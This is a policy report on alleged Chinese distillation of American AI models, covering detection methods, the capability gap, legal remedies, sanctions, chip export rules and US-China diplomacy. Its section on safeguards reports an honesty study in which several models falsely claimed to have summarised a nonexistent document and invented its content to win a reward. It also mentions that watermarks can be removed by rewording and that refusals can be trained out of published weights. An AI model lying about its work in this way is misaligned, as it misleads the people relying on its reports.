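A watermark would be better evidence because the provider chooses it. The provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", at each position, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing. A student trained on enough of this text may learn the same slight preference, and someone with the key can test for it by counting. If $g$ of the $n$ tokens the student writes are green, the result is

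$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

standard deviations from what chance would produce. For a student that writes 10,000 tokens, 5,200 of them green, $z = 4$, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. If the preference is half as strong, with 51% green, the test needs 40,000 tokens to reach the same result.

Even a clear positive result from a watermark test would only show that the student model had trained on watermarked text, which could have come from the web. The provider could address this by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. A student with that watermark must have learned from those accounts' answers, directly or through someone who passed them on. A distiller could probably weaken or remove the watermark by having another model reword the answers. No results of such a test on an accused company's model seem to be public.

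All of these tests check whether a teacher's text reached the student, but they cannot measure how much the student improved as a result. A few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model to give the wrong name for itself, and a developer who cleans its data well could gain a great deal and leave no trace.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

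SCSP estimated the gap in points from Epoch AI's chart. It was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had widened to about 9. The American frontier rose about 12 points in those ten months, so a 9-point gap equaled seven or eight months of progress. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158.

This pattern counts against distillation as the main explanation for the narrowing. Most of the narrowing had already happened by January 2025, and the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap then tripled while, by the agencies' account, DeepSeek continued to collect answers and Moonshot and others started. But the pattern doesn't rule out distillation as a cause. Developers everywhere had been training on ChatGPT's answers since 2023, and without distillation the gap might have grown to 15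 points instead of 9. SCSP, which regards distillation as a serious threat, says that benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

Distillation should let a model reach a given score with less computing, but so should better engineering, so computing figures alone don't show which one a developer relied on. For example, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about an eighth as much computing as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later and scored only 2 points higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145 in July 2025 after about as much computing as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, which came out 11 days later and scored 140. OpenAI could use its own stronger models as teachers, with full access to their reasoning, so having a strong teacher does not by itself explain Qwen's score, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly.

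The index may also overstate how good Chinese models are. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) finds Moonshot's K3 brittle, and he suspects that the company tuned it to do well on popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. Clark has an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, but Moonshot itself admits that K3 has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. If the true gap is wider than it appears from the scores, Chinese models have caught up less, and distillation has less progress to explain.

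K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that compares AI models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance only by distilling American models. The result is good evidence that distillation isn't the only source of their progress, since a model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to beat it. But it doesn't show how capable K3 would have been without distillation.

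### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

The US government is concerned about lost guardrails as well as competition. In April 2026 Kratsios warned that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", Axios reported.

A model trained on collected answers could plausibly lack the original's safeguards. A provider trains its model to refuse some requests, and often runs separate software that blocks others. A distiller can't copy that software from the answers, and can copy the refusals only if the collection contains some. A collection of solutions to programming problems will contain very few. But the student models in the 2023 imitation experiments did learn to decline certain requests, because ChatGPT's refusals were in their training data.

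The MATS researchers tested seven models on five scenarios in which lying brings a reward, and the results were mixed. In one scenario, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a 50-page document and says that only candidates who answer yes will get the job. K3 lied in about 1% of 120 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were also close to zero. GLM 5.2 lied in 63% to 69% of trials and invented a summary of the nonexistent document.

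Moonshot and Z.AI are both on the agencies' list, yet Moonshot's K3 behaved like the American flagships and Z.AI's GLM did not. Two American open-weight models lied even more often than GLM, Meta's Llama 74% of the time and Google's Gemma 87%. Accusations of distillation against developers therefore don't by themselves explain which models were honest in this test. Much of GLM's behaviour also depended on the setting. Its rate fell to 43% when the instructions contained only the date, and to between 20% and 40% when they called it any kind of assistant. These scenarios measure a model's willingness to lie for an obvious reward, not whether it would help someone build a weapon.

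Kratsios was speaking about political neutrality, and the Chinese models do differ from the American ones in that respect. The researchers asked about six topics that are sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. The American models answered without censorship more than 95% of the time. Qwen never did, and recited the official position. GLM answered without censorship 17% of the time, or 85% when told it was Claude. Telling it that its developer was in the West had nearly as large an effect, so the name Claude was not essential.

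In K3's case, Moonshot's API rejected 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model. The other eight, on Xinjiang, got the official line. A developer adds a filter like this on purpose, and it would be there whether or not Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up more control than it could lose through distillation, because anyone with the necessary chips can then train the model to stop refusing requests. This applies to K3 as much as to OpenAI's gpt-oss.

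### Military and state use

Armies can also use openly published weights. SCSP found documented cases of the state using DeepSeek and Qwen models and doing research with them, but only indirect ties between the state and MiniMax and Moonshot. The documented government uses mostly date from 2025 and 2026, after R1 came out.

"State use" includes users as different as a city office that answers residents' letters and a weapons laboratory. Even when the user is clearly military, its use of a model does not show that the model's useful ability came from an American company's answers. SCSP describes a path from an American API through a reseller to a student model and then to a state system, but says this path illustrates the general mechanism and has not been traced for every model.

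The evidence of state use and the evidence of large-scale collection mostly concern different companies or different periods. DeepSeek has some of the best-documented state use, but Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 exchanges to it. MiniMax allegedly collected more than 80 times as many but has only indirect ties to the state. Of the four companies, only Alibaba has both documented state use and a very large alleged collection, but Anthropic dates that collection to April to June 2026, too late to have contributed to the Qwen models that government bodies adopted in 2025.

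Linking copied answers to a military advantage would require showing that the military relies on something the student model could not do before it learned from the teacher. Summarising reports would not meet that test, since any good open-weight model can do it, including American ones that a Chinese officer could download. Breaking into computer networks with an AI agent is more worrying because it relies on programming with tools. Anthropic says Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba sought that ability, and the best hosted models are still better at it. Nobody has publicly traced such an ability from an American model's answers to a Chinese military system.

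## Rules on who may buy access and train on the answers

Distillation is not illegal, as The Straits Times points out, so an American provider that wants to stop it relies mostly on the contract its customers accept when they open an account. That contract does not bind people who get the answers second-hand, and it is hard to enforce in China. The US government has broader powers, and since April 2026 it has been working out how to use them.

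### Contracts and regional bans

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict customers from training competing systems without its permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the provider can close the account or sue.

Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This rule is broader than a ban on training on the answers, because a Chinese developer breaks it by buying access for any purpose, even to fix a bug. A breach is also easier to prove, because Anthropic needs to show only who the customer was, not how it used the answers.

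Both rules are weak against a developer that buys logs from a reseller or downloads a collection of Claude's answers from Hugging Face, because that developer has agreed to nothing with Anthropic. The reseller may have opened its accounts in strangers' names. If Anthropic identified a developer in Beijing and won a lawsuit in California, it would still have to collect the money. Closing accounts is quicker but achieves little by itself. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, it took only hours for new accounts to replace the ones Anthropic banned.

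### Copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud

Copyright gives providers little help. American copyright law requires a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself is not protected. Even if it were, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to object to others training on it, because they have argued in court that training a model on other people's copyrighted text can be fair use.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A file of weights fits that description well, but an answer that anyone can buy does not. Just Security calls it a novel question whether outputs collected on a large scale could qualify. A provider would have a better case over reasoning traces that it deliberately withholds. The law also allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so it would matter whether the distiller used a false name.

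The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers unauthorised access to computers. Just Security considers it a more direct fit because the accused companies allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. It would be much less useful against a customer who opened an account honestly and then trained a rival model, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain.

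Prosecutors would also struggle to bring anyone in China to trial. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked extraction.

### What competitors may tell each other

Providers can share evidence about suspicious accounts, but their lawyers worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed.

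The article argues that sharing narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably survive a legal challenge. But companies would have to assess each case separately, which is slow given that a distiller can replace an account in hours. Jointly deciding which customers to refuse would presumably be legally riskier than sharing a list of suspicious addresses.

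The US government has addressed similar antitrust doubts before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the two agencies for an equivalent statement on distillation. Such a statement would let companies share more but would not require them to.

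### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026, the White House science office released NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. In it, the administration promises to share information about foreign distillation with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

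The memo contains no prohibitions or penalties. Its main legal value is that it states the government's position, which officials can cite when they act under other powers.

### The House bill

The day before the memo came out, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for a bill that would go further, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced it a week earlier as the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

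The bill as introduced covers the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction counts as an attack if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

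The government may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, and a focus on particular abilities. Honest customers can produce some of the same patterns, as in the base-rate examples.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to assess which foreign entities had carried out attacks or supplied the accounts for them. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. The president could then choose to freeze their property in the United States and prohibit transactions involving it.

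A committee of government agencies would also have to vote on whether to add attackers to the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks after the first assessment. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges in 2025 would not by themselves require a vote, though the government could list the company under its existing powers.

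FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill and says it would close a loophole in the chip controls. The Center for Data Innovation also supports legislation but objects that this definition is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. A provider can rewrite its terms at any time, and doing so would change which foreign customers the US government could punish.

A broad rule could affect routine work on models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that synthetic data is arguably the most useful method AI researchers have for improving models day to day, and that all synthetic data from a model you do not own is arguably distillation. Academics and American builders of open models once worried about a contract clause that nobody enforced against them, and they would have more reason to worry about a statute.

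The bill addresses part of this objection. It excludes training that complies with the provider's terms or has the provider's permission, and its penalties apply only to foreign persons, so an American university could not end up on the list.

The bill defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not just those in China or Russia. On paper, this could include a doctoral student in Toronto who uses an account in her own name, trains a small model on the answers, and breaks a term of service she has never read. Officials are unlikely to sanction her, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the project. Congress could remove most of this risk by dropping the third condition, which covers breaking a provider's terms. The first two conditions would still cover the false accounts and hidden routes that American companies have complained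 about.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Just Security reported that Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

The executive branch can act without waiting for Congress. On 23 July 2026, the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses into intellectual property theft.

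The Entity List is the easier of the two to use. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organisation threatens American security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already appears to meet that standard.

But the Entity List failed to stop Z.AI, one of the accused companies. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the three agencies named it in their advisory in September 2026. The list restricts exports of goods, software and technology, and it is doubtful whether an answer from a hosted model is any of these. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on the restricted business.

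Full blocking sanctions would go further by barring American companies from all business with the target. US sanctions law can penalise a company even if it did not know who its customer was, so providers and cloud companies would have a strong reason to check identities more carefully. The target could also lose foreign investors, customers and cloud suppliers, which would hurt it even if it kept collecting answers through false accounts.

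The Just Security article recommends first adding the Chinese developers to the Entity List. A new executive order would then let the government sanction individual researchers and resellers, and stop American cloud companies from renting training capacity to the listed developers. Full sanctions on the developers would come last. The article argues that gradual steps leave Beijing and the developers a reason to bargain, as long as Washington states what they must do to have the measures lifted.

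Sanctions would also affect American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. According to Just Security, these companies would face hard questions about payments, hosting and licences, and transition periods and general licences could limit the disruption. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

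As of 15 October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy aimed at the practice, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

### Rented chips and identity checks

In November the government acted on computing power instead. Chinese developers had been able to rent advanced American chips located in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

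Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a datacenter will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take about five months to repeat the official training run of DeepSeek's V3. The rule also applies to datacenter operators that had no part in importing the chips.

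Operators that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the bureau said on 1 December it would consider requests case by case.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

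The rule could affect some sales of answers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote computing to train or supply models for Chinese companies. It might therefore cover a provider that runs its model in a foreign datacenter. It seems not to cover models served from inside the United States, since it concerns chips after export.

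Even abroad, a distiller might stay below the threshold. RAND's upper estimate for the cost of running a model is half a cent per thousand tokens. At that cost, if chips rented for $2 an hour and each exchange contained 12,000 output tokens, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would have kept about 180 chips busy for three months. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days would have needed about 800 chips, or far fewer if most exchanges were short agent steps.

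The rule requires chip suppliers to ask whether a datacenter's customers are Chinese. If the datacenter refuses to give enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. AI providers could similarly be required to establish who is behind each large account. This would work better against invented names than against real people who register for somebody else. The Indonesians who were paid a dollar each to open Claude accounts, for example, could have shown genuine identity documents. Checks on who pays for an account and where its answers go would be harder to evade, but customers would have to reveal more about their business.

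The November rule also removed the export control classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had never enforced the regulations that contained this classification.

### Selling the best models to fewer customers

A provider can also restrict its strongest model to vetted customers, or offer it only inside its own products. Lambert writes in Interconnects that developers will do the second if they really consider distillation an extreme risk, and that Anthropic is free to do so. He doubts that any leading developer will risk giving up its API soon.

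Moving a model into the provider's own products might not stop distillation. Users of a chat app or programming tool still receive answers, and some of the alleged collecting already relied on shared subscriptions.

Selling only to vetted customers should work better, but Anthropic would lose far more sales. At 32 cents each, all 45 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the four Chinese companies would have cost about $14 million, while customers who each spend over $1 million a year bring Anthropic at least $1 billion. Anthropic could vet and keep many of these large customers, but would lose some to rivals that vet less strictly. It would also have to turn away many startups, students and research groups too small to be worth vetting, and some of them would switch to Chinese open-weight models.

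A temporary restriction would cost less. If a model's special value as a teacher fades within months, as Lambert expected of Claude Opus 4.6, a provider could sell it only to vetted customers at first and open the API later. But customers will also pay most for the model in those first few months, because nothing else is as good.

### Whether limiting chips works better

Lambert thinks limiting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation. Chips are physical goods that somebody has to ship and install. He considers it almost impossible to block distillation completely when the requests come through many accounts.

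Reports from November only partly support him. Z.AI missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, providers can slow a rival without blocking distillation completely. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and a developer would be more comfortable blaming a delay on American safeguards than on its own mistakes.

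The chip rule could have larger effects. The same person said it could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes in architecture, not distillation.

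Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that limits on distillation and limits on remote computing affect different stages of development. Blocking distillation hurts Chinese developers sooner, because they use collected answers in the later training that improves an existing model. Limits on remote computing mainly affect the initial training of their next flagship model. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks switching to Chinese chips could eventually make these developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

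Training on purchased answers can make up for a shortage of chips, so Washington can expect demand for Claude's answers to rise as the November rule takes effect. This is a reason to limit both chips and access to the answers, even if the limit on chips matters more.

### The dispute with Beijing

After Kratsios's April memo, the Chinese Embassy said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S.," Michigan Public (2026) reported. The State Department sent Beijing a formal message about distillation that month, according to Just Security. The two governments discussed the subject again at the Chengdu meetings in July, where Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice.

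Distillation happens in both countries, as China's Ministry of Commerce says, and Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is an example. That case is only weakly comparable to what Anthropic alleges, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and Thinking Machines needed no false accounts to use them.

Some critics in the United States accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, responded to Anthropic's February accusations by calling it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. It adds that the government's interest in security does not depend on whether the companies are innocent.

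The point about the courts is good because authors can sue Anthropic much more easily than Anthropic can sue MiniMax. The security argument depends on copied abilities reaching the Chinese military, which nobody has publicly shown. The charge of hypocrisy counts against the companies when they call training on someone else's text theft in itself, but their complaint about false accounts is much stronger.

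Four days after Bessent's threat of sanctions, the state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Relations then improved for a while, and Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The November chip rule came out days before they met again, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures unless the two sides resolved the matter.

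Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. China's account includes a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment covers whether Chinese developers may train on Claude's answers. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
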